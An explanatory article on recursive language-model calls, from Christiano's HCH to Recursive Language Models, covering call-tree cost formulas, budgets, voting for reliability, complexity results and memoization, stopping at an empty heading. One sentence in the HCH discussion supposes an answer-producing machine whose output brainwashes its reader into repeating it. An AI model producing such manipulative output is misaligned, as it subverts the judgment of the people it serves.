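# The exponential cost of deep recursive model calls, and how caching, pointers and lazy evaluation reduce it

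## What recursive model calls are and where the idea comes from

A recursive model call is a request that a language model sends to another language model, often a copy of itself, while still working on a request it received. The calling model splits its question into smaller questions, waits for the answers and combines them. Each model that receives a smaller question can split it again. If every call makes ten more, each extra level multiplies the number of calls at the bottom by ten, and this exponential growth makes deep recursion expensive. Programmers have long used techniques to avoid similar waste in ordinary code. Caching stores an answer for the next time the same question comes up. Pointers let one call pass data to another without reading it, and lazy evaluation delays work until something needs the result.

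Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, described the idea in the 2010s, before the programs that now use it were written. Their version had people in place of models, and it is still easier to picture.

### A multiplication shared among workers

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the non-profit research organisation Ought, reviews ways of dividing hard problems among people who each work for only 15 minutes. In a small example, a worker receives the question "What is 351 * 5019?" and delegates the arithmetic. She asks "What is 300 * 5019?" and gets 1,505,700, then asks "What is 50 * 5019?" and gets 250,950. Finally, she asks for the sum of those two results and the remaining 5,019, and returns the reply, 1,761,669, as her answer.

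A different worker handles each sub-question. The worker who computes 300 * 5019 sees only that question and cannot tell that it is part of computing 351 * 5019. She can also split her own question, for instance by asking another worker for 3 * 5019 and adding two zeros to the end of the reply.

A *call tree* consists of all the calls behind one top-level question, with a link from each call to the one that made it. Its *depth* is the number of levels of sub-calls below the first call. The depth is 1 if the three helpers answer unaided and 2 if one of them asks a helper of their own for 3 * 5019. The *branching factor*, b, is the number of sub-calls one call makes, which is 3 for the worker at the top. A call's *context* is everything available to it when it acts. For the worker at the top, that means the original question, the sub-questions she has asked so far and the replies to them.

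Ought also considers combining short tasks in a relay, in which each worker receives the problem and the previous worker's notes and improves on them. A relay can do far more than one person can in 15 minutes, but everything important has to fit into notes that the next worker can read in the time available. A tree spreads the material over many contexts, and the worker at the top reads only the replies.

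If a human worker's clock keeps running while she waits for replies, the whole tree has to finish within the top worker's 15 minutes, which defeats the purpose. Ought prefers to stop the clock at each sub-question and have a fresh worker continue from the written record once the reply arrives. Anything the earlier worker knew but did not write down is lost. Language models already fit this scheme, because a model normally retains nothing from one request to the next except the text that someone supplies.

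### HCH, the version without a limit

Ought's workers share a fixed number of calls. Removing that limit gives HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", an idealised process that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defined in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post that first appeared in January 2016. The definition starts with a man named Hugh and a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating what Hugh would reply if he could consult that same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, with no limit on the length of the chain, which is why the name contains itself.

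Christiano meant HCH mainly as a specification. If an AI system is to follow a person's considered judgment rather than her first reaction, someone has to define considered judgment. Defining it as "whatever she would conclude after thinking for long enough" leaves open how long, under what conditions and with whose help. HCH gives an exact definition, in which every part is a stretch of ordinary work by a person with good assistants. Christiano considered it the best way then available to define "a human's enlightened judgment", though he also granted in the post that it has plenty of problems.

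The small steps also had their own appeal. Developers who train a system only on its results learn little about how it reaches them. A bad answer from HCH would have to pass through a series of steps, each of which a person chose, which offers some reassurance but falls well short of a guarantee. Ought points out that every worker can act sensibly on what she sees while the whole computation goes wrong, because nobody sees all of it.

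No one can run HCH, so any practical system has to use a substitute. One of Christiano's substitutes uses an algorithm that predicts what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. The substitute can't be more capable than the algorithm, and Christiano guessed that it would be somewhat less capable.

In the comments on the post, Richard Kennaway questioned where any work gets done in a process with no last copy, since if Hugh responds by asking the machine, the simulated Hugh must do the same. Vaniver replied that this depends on how Hugh handles questions. If he passes every question on unchanged, the calls continue forever without producing anything. But if he answers what he can and splits only what is too complicated, he will usually reach questions small enough to answer outright. He can also pass along a record of how the question has been divided so far, which helps to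 catch circles in which A depends on B, B on C, and C on A.

"Unlimited depth" in HCH means that the depth has no cap, though a sensible run still ends. Christiano agreed with a commenter called cousin_it that if questions keep leading to more questions forever, the definition no longer specifies a single process. Several patterns of answers can satisfy it, and some of them may be bad. In cousin_it's example, the machine returns a text that brainwashes its reader into returning the same text.

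HCH has a weak and a strong version. In *weak HCH*, the process just described, the copies exchange plain questions and answers. *Strong HCH* adds pointers and lets a participant send follow-up messages to the same copy. In one of Ought's examples, a worker asks for the size of a football field, receives the figure for an American one, and then asks "What about a soccer field?" In weak HCH, that second question would go to a fresh copy, who could not tell what it was about. Both versions branch into trees. "HCH" alone can refer to either version, but in later discussions Christiano usually meant the strong one.

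Cousin_it proposed a tree with ten levels of people, each with one day to work and ten queries to make, for a total of more than a billion days of work. Christiano put the result "in the ballpark" of starting without calculus and arriving at general relativity, at least if the people could use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it was also less optimistic, arguing that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. Neither side offered an experiment. They disagreed about whether people can divide a hard subject so that no one ever has to learn it as a whole, a problem that adding more levels may not solve.

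### Programs that call models

The best-known recent programs of this kind were designed to solve a more practical problem. A language model can take in only so much text at once, and even within that limit, its answers tend to get worse as the text gets longer. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, MIT, December 2025, revised May 2026) proposed keeping the long text outside the model. The program it describes, a Recursive Language Model or RLM, stores the user's prompt as a variable in a running Python session, and the model works on the prompt by writing code.

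The model's instructions include an example that shows one pass through the loop. Suppose the prompt contains about a million characters of documents, and the question is how many jobs the author of *The Great Gatsby* had.

1. The program opens the session, loads the documents into a variable and adds a function that sends text to a language model and brings back the reply.
2. The model at the top, which the researchers call the root, receives a short description of the prompt, such as its length and its opening words, and directions for getting at the rest.
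3. The root replies with code. Here the code cuts the documents into ten pieces and sends each piece to a model together with the question.
4. The session runs the code and keeps the ten replies as variables. The root gets back only a shortened version of whatever the code printed, so its own context stays small.
5. The root writes more code if it needs to. In this case it makes an eleventh sub-call, which merges the ten replies into one answer.
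6. Once the root marks an answer as final, the loop stops and the program returns that answer to the user.

The call tree has a root and eleven sub-calls, so b is 11 and the depth is 1. The root counts as one call here even though the loop may go back to the same model many times. The software's documentation, *Using the RLM Client*, gives a default limit of 30 rounds. From outside, only the input text and the output text are visible, and the software's notes, *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, give this as the reason for calling the whole arrangement a language model.

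Earlier agents could delegate too, but many had to write out each sub-task in words, one after another, so they could delegate only a few. In an RLM, the sub-call is a function inside a program, so two lines of code can make a sub-call for every slice of the prompt, or for every pair of slices. This lets the program handle questions that depend on nearly every line of a long document. It also means that b depends on a loop in the code and can be very large, whereas a person with 15 minutes can ask only a limited number of questions.

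The recursion is only one level deep by default. At this depth of 1, a sub-call goes to a plain language model, which has no Python session and can't call anything else. At depth 0, the root can't make sub-calls and has only its code. From depth 2 upwards, the root can make a plain sub-call for a simple job, such as summarising a passage, or start a complete new RLM, with its own session and loop, for a job that needs dividing up further. If a call at the deepest permitted level asks for another RLM, the program silently makes a plain call instead. These settings are upper limits, so a run with a depth limit of 3 may use only one level.

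Sub-calls can also use a different model from the caller. In their experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5, Zhang and colleagues used that model for the root call and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls below it, to reduce cost. DSPy, a software library for building programs around language models, supports the same arrangement in its *RLM* module. Its documentation recommends a strong model for planning the search and a cheap one for reading snippets. In HCH, by contrast, every participant is the same person with the same abilities. In a mixed system, a question may get a worse answer simply because it arises lower in the tree, so comparisons with HCH have to allow for that.

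At least one paper connects the two lines of work. Among earlier methods for long texts, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 paper, co-written by Christiano, on summarising books recursively with human feedback. But Zhang and colleagues wanted a program that people could afford to use on long documents today. Christiano wanted a standard for good judgment, and he could ignore how much computation it would take because nobody was going to run HCH directly.

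HCH and RLMs differ most clearly in depth. HCH has no depth limit, and even the limited tree in cousin_it's question had ten levels of people, which is a depth of nine. Zhang and colleagues treat a depth of 1 as standard for RLMs and tested nothing beyond 3, with results that vary by model and task. They leave the risk of "exploding sub-call costs", among other problems, to future work.

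## Estimating what a call tree will cost

*Recursive Language Models* leaves the problem of exploding costs to future work. A first estimate of a call tree's cost needs only the branching factor, the depth and the price of one call, so it can be made before running anything.

### Counting and pricing the calls

Suppose that every call above the bottom level makes exactly b sub-calls. The tree then has 1 call at the top, b calls one level down, b^2 on the next level and b^d at depth d. The total is

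N = 1 + b + b^2 + ... + b^d = (b^(d+1) - 1)/(b - 1)

The short form comes from multiplying the sum by b and subtracting the original. Every term cancels except b^(d+1) and 1, which leaves (b - 1)N = b^(d+1) - 1.

Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. The table below assumes that an average call reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists one of the strongest models on sale at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so such a call costs 12 cents. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, among the cheapest models from large developers, both cost $0.10 and $0.50 respectively (Simon Willison, *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*, 2026), so the same call costs 0.15 cents.

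| Depth | Calls at b = 5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | $0.72 | $0.01 |
| 2 | 31 | $3.72 | $0.05 |
| 3 | 156 | $18.72 | $0.23 |
| 6 | 19,531 | $2,344 | $29 |
| 10 | 12,207,031 | $1.46 million | $18,311 |

The estimated price of a call has to include everything the call does. An RLM's loop may query the model 30 times before it returns an answer, and every query adds to the bill. Willison also warns that per-token prices are no longer a good way to compare models, because models use very different numbers of reasoning tokens on the same problem. A small trial run therefore gives a better estimate of the average cost per call than a price list. The estimate should also include discounts, such as Anthropic's rate of only $0.20 per million tokens for input read from its cache. If 8,000 of the 10,000 input tokens are instructions that every call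 shares, the discount roughly halves the 12 cents.

At b = 5, about four-fifths of the calls are on the bottom level, however deep the tree is, so most of the money goes on the smallest questions. In the tree of depth 6, moving only the 15,625 bottom calls to a cheap model cuts the bill from $2,344 to about $492, provided the cheap model can answer them.

### How much depth a budget buys

Turning the formula round gives the depth that a given number of calls can pay for:

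d = log_b(1 + (b - 1)N) - 1

At 12 cents a call, $100 buys 833 calls. That is enough for a full tree of depth 4, which needs 781 calls, but far too few for depth 5, which needs 3,906. At one-eightieth of the price, the cheap models let the same $100 pay for two more complete levels, reaching depth 6, and part of a third.

Each further level multiplies the cost by roughly b, so multiplying the budget by b buys one more level. On a fixed budget, a tenfold fall in prices adds about 1.4 levels at b = 5 and one level at b = 10. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% in July 2026, a fivefold cut that adds about one level at b = 5. The cut from $10 to $8 that came with Claude Fable 5.2 adds about a seventh of a level at the same b.

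Cheaper models make shallow trees affordable for more people, but they help little with going from depth 3 to depth 10, which takes a budget about 78,000 times as large at b = 5.

### Total work and waiting time

In the comments on Christiano's HCH post, cousin_it described a tree with ten levels, in which each person makes ten queries and works for one day. Counting the person at the top as the first level, the tree contains 1 + 10 + ... + 10^9 = 1,111,111,111 people. Together they work about 1.1 billion person-days, or 3 million person-years.

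Christiano guessed that such a tree would get as far as general relativity, and cousin_it doubted it. The arithmetic can't settle this because it estimates how much work the tree takes, not how good its answer is. Cousin_it also asked what a typical day would look like for people at different levels, and nobody in the thread answered.

Three million years of work can be finished in ten days if each person sends out all ten questions at once. Everyone on the same level can then work at the same time, so the wait is only as long as one path from top to bottom. This would take a billion people on the bottom level alone. If everyone instead waits for each reply before asking the next question, only one person works at a time, and the wait equals the total work.

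Most real problems fall between these extremes, because some questions depend on the answers to others. Suppose each person asks five questions, reads the replies and then asks the other five. The total work stays the same, but each level now waits for the level below it twice, so the wait is 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 days, or nearly three years. The branching factor for waiting time is the number of rounds in which a caller asks its questions.

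The same distinction applies to models. At 20 seconds per call, the tree of depth 10 in the table would take under four minutes if every level ran fully in parallel, and almost eight years if the calls ran one after another. No ordinary customer can make ten million calls at once. With 1,000 running at a time, the job would take at least 2.8 days. The wait is always at least as long as the longest path takes, and at least the combined time of all the calls divided by the number that can run at once.

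In the system that *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes, the parent model decides whether its sub-calls run serially or in parallel. A model can choose badly. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the RLM results, reports a query at depth 2 that took 741.5 seconds. Token use did not rise to match such delays, which the paper attributes to models launching one sub-call after another to check answers they already had.

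### When depth is cheap and when it explodes

Allowing deep recursion adds calls only if the problem requires that depth. Suppose a document has 10 million tokens and a model can read 100,000 at a time. The top call divides the document into ten parts of 1 million tokens, and each of the ten calls below it divides its part into ten pieces of 100,000. The 100 pieces each take one call, so the whole tree has 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 calls and a depth of 2.

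A document ten times as long would need one more level and 1,111 calls. The number of calls still grows exponentially with depth, but depth grows only with the logarithm of the document's length, and the two effects cancel. The number of calls ends up roughly proportional to the amount of text. If a program does the cutting, the bottom calls read the document once between them, which costs about $80 on Claude Fable 5.2 and $1 on GPT-6 Luna. (On Claude Haiku 5.5 it costs about $5. With the question added, each piece just exceeds the 100,000 tokens above which that model's price rises fivefold.)

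A flat arrangement would save the ten calls in the middle. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) explains why this stops working for larger jobs. The top call has to read every reply, so it can have at most as many sub-calls as the size of its context divided by the length of a reply. With replies of 1,000 tokens and room for 100,000, the limit is 100. Beyond that, an intermediate level of calls has to combine the replies.

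The cancellation depends on the pieces being separate. If the ten pieces overlap so much that each contains a fifth of its parent's text, the document needs three levels and 1,111 calls. If each contains half, it needs seven levels and more than 11 million calls, which is ruinously expensive even though the depth is still logarithmic. A useful check is to compare the combined size of the sub-questions with the size of the question they came from.

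In the HCH thread, Richard Kennaway suggested that Hugh should ask the machine only questions "smaller" than his own. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) builds this rule into a program called λ-RLM. Every recursive call must receive a smaller input than its caller, which guarantees that the run ends. The program also fixes how it divides the input, so a formula can bound the cost. An ordinary RLM isn't guaranteed to end, because the model may write code that passes the input on without shrinking it.

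Shrinking the problem makes the run finite, but it can still be enormous if each level removes only a little. Suppose 20 meetings each need one of three rooms, and some pairs can't share a room. One way to search is to try each room for the first meeting and, for each choice, pass the other 19 meetings to a sub-call. Each level removes one meeting, so the tree has a depth of 20 and, if nothing stops it early, about 5.2 billion calls. If ten of the meetings were on Monday and ten on Tuesday, and neither group affected the other, splitting them at the top would reduce this to 177,147 calls.

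Often no such division exists, and strictly capping the depth doesn't solve this. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that recursion to a fixed depth is no more powerful than managing a single context by summarising it, so some problems need deeper recursion as they grow.

### The effective branching factor

A full tree is the worst case for a given b and d. A call in the room search can stop as soon as two meetings clash, and a worker who knows the answer to a question doesn't need to split it. Some sub-questions will also repeat. Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's post, expected that a tree of calls used to find a mathematical proof might prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches.

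The *effective branching factor*, m, is the average number of new sub-calls per call that still have to be run after every saving. A call that answers directly counts as zero. The top call leads on average to m such calls on the next level and m^2 on the level after, so the expected total number of calls is 1 + m + m^2 + ..., with one term for each level the run permits. The terms grow with depth if m is above 1. If m is below 1, they shrink, and the total approaches 1/(1 - m) even with no limit on depth.

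| m | Expected calls, depth limit 3 | Depth limit 10 | Depth limit 30 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 11 | 31 | infinite |
| 1.2 | 5.4 | 32 | 1,419 | infinite |
| 2 | 15 | 2,047 | 2.1 billion | infinite |

At a depth limit of 3, call trees with m = 0.9 and m = 1.2 cost similar amounts, where m is the average number of further calls each call makes. At a limit of 30, the second tree costs about 150 times as much as the first. A short trial can therefore look affordable and give almost no indication of what a deep run will cost, unless someone uses the trial to estimate m.

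To estimate b from a finished tree, divide the number of sub-calls by the number of calls that were allowed to branch, which excludes the calls at the bottom. A full tree of depth 3 with b = 5 has 155 sub-calls and 31 calls that could branch, and 155/31 = 5. Dividing by all 156 calls would give 155/156. Including the bottom calls always gives a result just below 1, because every call except the top one is a sub-call.

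At b = 5, m falls below 1 only when savings remove more than four out of every five sub-calls. Several partial savings can combine to do this. If half the calls are answered directly and stored answers cover half of the remaining sub-questions, m is 5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. Skipping a third of the remaining sub-calls lowers m to 0.83. This calculation assumes the savings are independent, but they may not be, because the questions that are easy to answer directly could also be the ones that come up most often.

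Runs can also vary widely around the average. Suppose each call has an 18% chance of splitting its question into five and otherwise answers at once. Then m is 0.9 and the average run takes 10 calls. But 82% of runs take a single call, while those that split at the top take 51 on average, and some take far more. A budget therefore needs to account for the largest runs as well as the mean. The formula also assumes that m is the same at every level. If questions get easier on the way down, m will fall with depth and the estimate will be too high. If a model keeps splitting questions it could have answered, the estimate will be too low.

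### The work that splitting adds

The calling model has to write each sub-question, and the called model has to interpret it without the background and write a reply the caller can use. Solving the problem in a single call requires none of this work.

In 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants. In six of them, the groups worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, and participants generally had 90 seconds for each contribution. Questions that would take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least 1 to 2 hours when a group split them up, or roughly twelve times as long. In the cost formula with b = 5, adding about one and a half levels raises the cost by the same factor.

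The groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted, so the figure is partly an estimate of how long the rest would have taken. Ought called the sessions exploratory and thought the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It also suspected that the 90-second limit made the work unnecessarily frantic, and came to prefer limiting how many characters each person could read and write. To save time, it introduced "oracles", participants with the full background and unlimited time who answered the less interesting sub-questions directly, so that each answer replaced a whole branch of the tree.

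Ought's relay experiments also took a lot of work. Participants worked on mathematical programming puzzles in ten-minute turns. They solved 4 of 40 puzzles in 281 attempts, which took about 47 hours in total. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone, so splitting the work may not explain all of the failures.

Models read and write much faster than people, so a factor of twelve in time probably doesn't carry over to them, but they can still lose information at each handover. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) estimates this loss from records of working agents. When a research agent's search returned exactly one result, the agent used it in its next message 57% of the time. In a separate set of 1,012 runs by groups of agents, about one brief in sixteen sent the receiving agent off target. Multiplying the 57% by the share of briefs that kept the agent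 on target gives 53.6% as the share of findings that survives each extra level. By this estimate, a system with three levels of agents delivers 28.7% of what a single agent would, and one with four levels delivers 15.4%.

These percentages are probably too pessimistic. An agent may ignore a search result because it is useless, which is not a loss, and search results are only a stand-in for reports from sub-calls. Rong He also counts a misunderstood brief as a total loss and describes the resulting penalty as an upper bound. It is still plausible that more information is lost as calls get deeper, because each level can leave something out.

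A single agent also has overhead, because it keeps rereading a growing record of its work. In the same study, an agent that ran for ten times as many rounds used about 25 times as many tokens. At equal spending, two levels of agents did better than one only when a task involved at least about 403 separate findings, because splitting smaller tasks cost more than it saved.

### Paying for reliability

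As Ought observes in its taxonomy, the more calls a computation makes, the more likely it is that at least one fails. If each call is right 99% of the time and every answer matters, all 156 calls in a full tree of depth 3 will be right in only 21% of runs. For the 19,531 calls at depth 6, the chance is almost zero. Many trees can tolerate some errors, because a caller may detect a strange reply or have another source for the same fact. When a tree can't tolerate errors, the usual remedy is to ask each question several times and take the most common answer.

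How many calls this adds depends on what the system repeats. If it asks three times for the final step of each call, with the same sub-answers in view each time, the total triples, so the tree of depth 3 goes from 156 calls to 468. If each of the three attempts also starts its own set of sub-calls, the branching factor triples to 15, and the total, including the three attempts at the top, reaches 10,848.

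Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, worked out how many votes a long task needs. Their system keeps sampling answers to a step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a single sample is right with probability p, and all the wrong samples agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 - p)/p)^k)

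This works only if p is above one half. Each vote added to the margin k then reduces the chance of a wrong decision by about the same factor, so k needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. Total cost therefore grows in proportion to s × ln s.

For the trees with b = 5, if p = 99% and the target for getting every call right is 95%, the formula gives a margin of 2 at depth 3, 3 at depth 6 and 5 at depth 10. Voting multiplies the number of calls by slightly more than the margin, so even at depth 10 it increases the number about as much as adding one level to the tree. With a weaker model, where p = 90%, the tree of depth 6 needs a margin of 6 and about 7.5 times as many calls as it would without voting.

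Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, which received the strategy, the previous move and the current position. With k = 3, the system made every move correctly. One step took 18 rounds, but most needed only the first three votes, so those votes accounted for almost all of the cost. The votes for a step could run in parallel, but each step had to wait for the previous one.

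One successful run at a single size is consistent with the predicted scaling but doesn't test it across sizes. The task was also unusually well suited to voting. The instructions supplied the strategy, every step had one correct answer that a program could compare exactly, and the errors were nearly independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. To keep errors independent, the system discarded answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, because the reasoning behind them had often gone wrong. When all the copies of a model tend to make the same mistake, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

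Open-ended questions raise another problem because two good answers may share few words, and two good ways of splitting a question may share no sub-questions. In preliminary work on multiplying large numbers, Meyerson and colleagues had models propose several ways to split each problem and other models vote for one. If the vote comes before any sub-questions run, the system spends compute on several proposals but expands only the winner, so the branching factor stays the same.

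## What depth can compute, and what repeated questions add to the bill

The cost formulas apply to a call tree whether or not the task needs it. Whether a task needs many levels depends more on how much a system has to remember along the way than on how much work the task involves. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they take, makes this precise and explains why the same questions tend to recur in deep trees.

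### What each arrangement can solve

Complexity classes group problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, n. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in time at most polynomial in n, such as n^2 or n^3. *PSPACE* allows any amount of time but only a polynomial amount of memory, which is enough to work out who wins from a position in the board game Hex on an n-by-n board. *EXPTIME*, or EXP, allows time up to 2 raised to a polynomial in n. Working out who wins from a chess position on an n-by-n board takes exponential time. EXPTIME contains PSPACE, which contains P.

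*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* proves correspondences between these classes and ways of running a language model. In the table, S is the maximum number of tokens in any single call's context, and it must be at least the length of the input.

| Arrangement | What it can solve with contexts of size S | If S is polynomial in n |
|---|---|---|
| One unbroken context, no sub-calls | Problems that take time up to roughly S | P |
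| A fixed number of levels, or one context with summarising | Problems that take memory up to about S | PSPACE |
| Unlimited depth | Problems that take time up to exponential in S | EXPTIME |

An unbroken context grows with every step the model writes down, so it is full after about S steps. (Each new token can draw on all the earlier ones, so the exact limit lies somewhere between S and about S^2 steps of an ordinary computer.)

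Even with unlimited depth, recursion can produce only a limited set of answers, because only finitely many different questions fit into a context. The number of possible prompts is exponential in S, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already gives 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens. In principle, a computer could still fill in a table with the answer to every prompt, and the recursion could never produce anything outside that table. More elaborate control code and extra tools don't extend what the recursion can compute, provided that the tools stay within the same limits.

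These theorems prove only that a suitable model exists. The paper's experiments with logic puzzles and Go address whether training would produce one. Mathematicians have proved that EXPTIME is larger than P, so with polynomial contexts, unlimited depth solves problems that an unbroken context can't. Most researchers believe that EXPTIME is also larger than PSPACE, but no one has proved it. The known methods for running long computations in little memory don't come close to showing that the two are equal. One of the strongest, which an OpenAI model found and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists, simulates T steps of a simple one-tape computer in memory that grows like T^(2/5), which is still exponential when T is exponential.

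### Why a few levels do no more than good notes

A model that summarises its own context works until the context is nearly full, then replaces the contents with short notes and carries on. If the notes always include everything the rest of the computation depends on, the model can continue for as long as the computation requires. It is limited by how much it has to remember, and a computation with a small memory can still run for a time exponential in the size of that memory.

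One level of sub-calls can do the same thing. In the paper's construction, the top call only starts helpers. Each helper receives a description of the computation's current state, works through a batch of steps, and returns a new description. The top call then passes that description to a fresh helper. This is Ought's relay with a dispatcher added. Each batch has at least twice as many steps as the description has tokens, so writing the descriptions adds at most about half to the computation needed for the steps themselves.

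A tree with a few more levels of sub-calls still can't solve problems that need much more memory than S, whatever the calls do. If the tree has at most three levels of sub-calls, a computer that runs the calls one by one has at most four unfinished at a time. It only has to store those four contexts, so it can follow the whole run in a few times S of memory.

The earlier search for rooms for 20 meetings produced a tree of depth 20, but it doesn't need deep recursion. It only requires a record of the room being tried for each meeting, which fits in a few lines. A single context with careful notes could therefore go through the same possibilities in the same order. It would still have up to 3.5 billion complete timetables to check, because summarising removes the need for depth without reducing the work.

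A Recursive Language Model (RLM) of depth 1 can still do more than summarise. The theorem assumes that the input fits in the context and counts everything a call stores towards S, but neither condition applies to an RLM's Python session. Any system that can read and write large files is not bound by the PSPACE limit, even without recursion. A task doesn't need deep recursion if its working notes fit in one context. If they don't fit, keeping them in a file may still take less computation than a tree of recursive calls.

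Separate contexts can also help models generalize to longer solutions, apart from any gain in computing power. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained models on the same worked solutions in two ways. Some models saw the complete record at every step, and others saw only the current sub-question. On test problems like those in training, the models with the complete record needed more examples but caught up. On solutions only modestly longer than the training ones, their accuracy collapsed, while the models with isolated sub-questions stayed accurate. A model that sees the complete record can learn shortcuts. For example, if the result of some inner step always equals the final answer in the training data, the model can learn to copy that result, and it fails when the two differ. This is a good reason to isolate sub-questions, but a tree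 of depth 1 already isolates them.

### Running a computation backwards

Unlimited depth becomes useful when the working notes are too long for one participant to read and can't be stored elsewhere. This is the case in weak HCH, which has no pointers and limits how much each participant can read. Alignment researchers have nevertheless proved that weak HCH can solve every problem in EXPTIME.

The proof uses a *Turing machine*, the standard simplified model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that rests on one cell. The machine is always in one of a limited number of internal states. At each step, a fixed list of rules determines, from the state and the symbol under the head, which symbol the machine writes in that cell, which state it enters next, and whether the head stays put or moves one cell left or right.

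A machine that runs for exponentially many steps can fill an exponentially long tape, which no participant could read. The participants therefore never describe the whole tape. They ask about one cell at one moment. Such a question stays short even when it concerns a very late step, since a trillion has only 13 digits. There are two kinds of question:

- **Head question:** After step i, what state was the machine in, and what symbol was under the head?
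- **Cell question:** After step i, what symbol was j cells away from the head?

Suppose a worker receives the head question for step 20. She asks three questions about step 19: the head question, and the cell questions for the cells immediately to the left and right of the head. She needs the two neighbours because the head may have moved onto one of them. She then uses the rules to work out what the machine did next.

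A worker with a cell question for step 20 first asks the head question for step 19, and she learns from the answer what the machine wrote and where the head went. If her question is about the cell the machine just wrote to, she now knows the symbol. The step didn't change any other cell, so if her question is about one of those, she asks for its symbol after step 19, adjusting the distance for the head's move. Questions about step 0 need no further calls because every question includes the original input, which shows what was on the tape at the start.

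To solve the problem, the top participant asks the head question for a step by which the machine must have stopped, then checks whether the final state means yes or no. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* proves its theorem about unlimited depth in nearly the same way, but with separate questions for the machine's state, the head's position and a cell's contents.

### 93 million calls and 441 questions

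Let A(i) be the number of calls it takes to answer a head question about step i, counting the question itself, and let B(i) be the same for a cell question. A head question leads to one head question and two cell questions about the previous step, and a cell question leads to at most one of each:

A(i) = 1 + A(i-1) + 2B(i-1)

B(i) = 1 + A(i-1) + B(i-1)

A(0) and B(0) are both 1. The next values are A(1) = 4 and B(1) = 3, then A(2) = 11 and B(2) = 8. Each extra step soon multiplies the total by about 1 + √2, or 2.41.

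Nearly all of these calls repeat an earlier question. With each step back, the questions reach at most one cell further from the head on each side. There is 1 question about step 20, at most 3 about step 19, at most 5 about step 18, and so on, until there are at most 41 about step 0. The total is at most the sum of the first 21 odd numbers, which is 21^2, or 441 distinct questions.

| Steps | Calls, at most | Different questions, at most |
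|---|---|---|
| 5 | 168 | 36 |
| 10 | 13,859 | 121 |
| 20 | 93,222,357 | 441 |
| 40 | 4.2 quadrillion | 1,681 |

No machine reaches both limits. If the head never moves, the 20-step tree contains all 93,222,357 calls but only 61 different questions. If the head moves right at every step, the tree contains about 23.7 million calls and 251 different questions.

In the tree of 93 million calls, each question comes up more than 200,000 times on average. Caching the answers, known as *memoization*, removes all of that repetition. At the earlier price of 0.15 cents per call to a cheap model, it cuts the cost of 20 steps from about $140,000 to 66 cents. The effective branching factor drops from about 2.41 to just above 1 at the lower levels, because each level now introduces at most two more new questions than the level above did.

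Storing answers saves calls only when questions repeat. In the earlier example of a 10-million-token document, every call received a different piece of text, so a table of answers would have saved nothing. Storing answers can reduce the number of calls by at most a factor equal to the total number of calls divided by the number of different questions.

### What makes a stored answer safe to reuse

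Memoization is much older than language models. According to *Memoization for Unary Logic Programming* (2015), the word comes from machine learning, but researchers usually credit the technique to Stephen Cook. In 1971, Cook showed that an ordinary computer can work out the results of certain machines exponentially faster than the machines themselves.

*Simulation of Two-Way Pushdown Automata Revisited* (Glück, 2013) presents Cook's result as a short recursive program. These automata have an input tape that they can read in both directions and a stack of symbols, of which they can read and remove only the top one. An automaton that goes through every possible stack of n zeros and ones takes about 2^n steps. But its next step depends only on its state, its position on the input and the top symbol. Until it removes that symbol, nothing further down the stack can affect it, so if the same state,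 position and top symbol come up again, it will repeat the same steps up to that removal.

Without a table, Glück's program repeats the whole sub-computation each time it needs the result. Adding two lines, one to look for a stored result and one to store it, makes the running time proportional to the length of the input. The program then works out each combination only once, and each makes at most two further calls, so n combinations lead to at most 2n calls. The computer scientist Donald Knuth used Cook's theorem to find a fast way of searching for a word in a text. He said it was the first time automata theory had taught him to solve a practical programming problem better than he could before.

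A call tree meets the same condition if each answer depends only on the text of the question. Weak HCH meets it by design, as long as the participants always answer the same question in the same way. If the caller's identity or an earlier conversation can change the answer, the table must record that too, and fewer calls will match a stored entry.

The table can also catch endless recursion. In Glück's deterministic program, if a question comes up again before its first occurrence has an answer, the run will never end, because the second occurrence will lead to a third. A later version of the program marks each question as "in progress" when work on it begins, and stops if it reaches a question that already has the mark. This would detect the circular questions that Vaniver worried about, but only if the wording is identical each time.

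### Time, depth and memory

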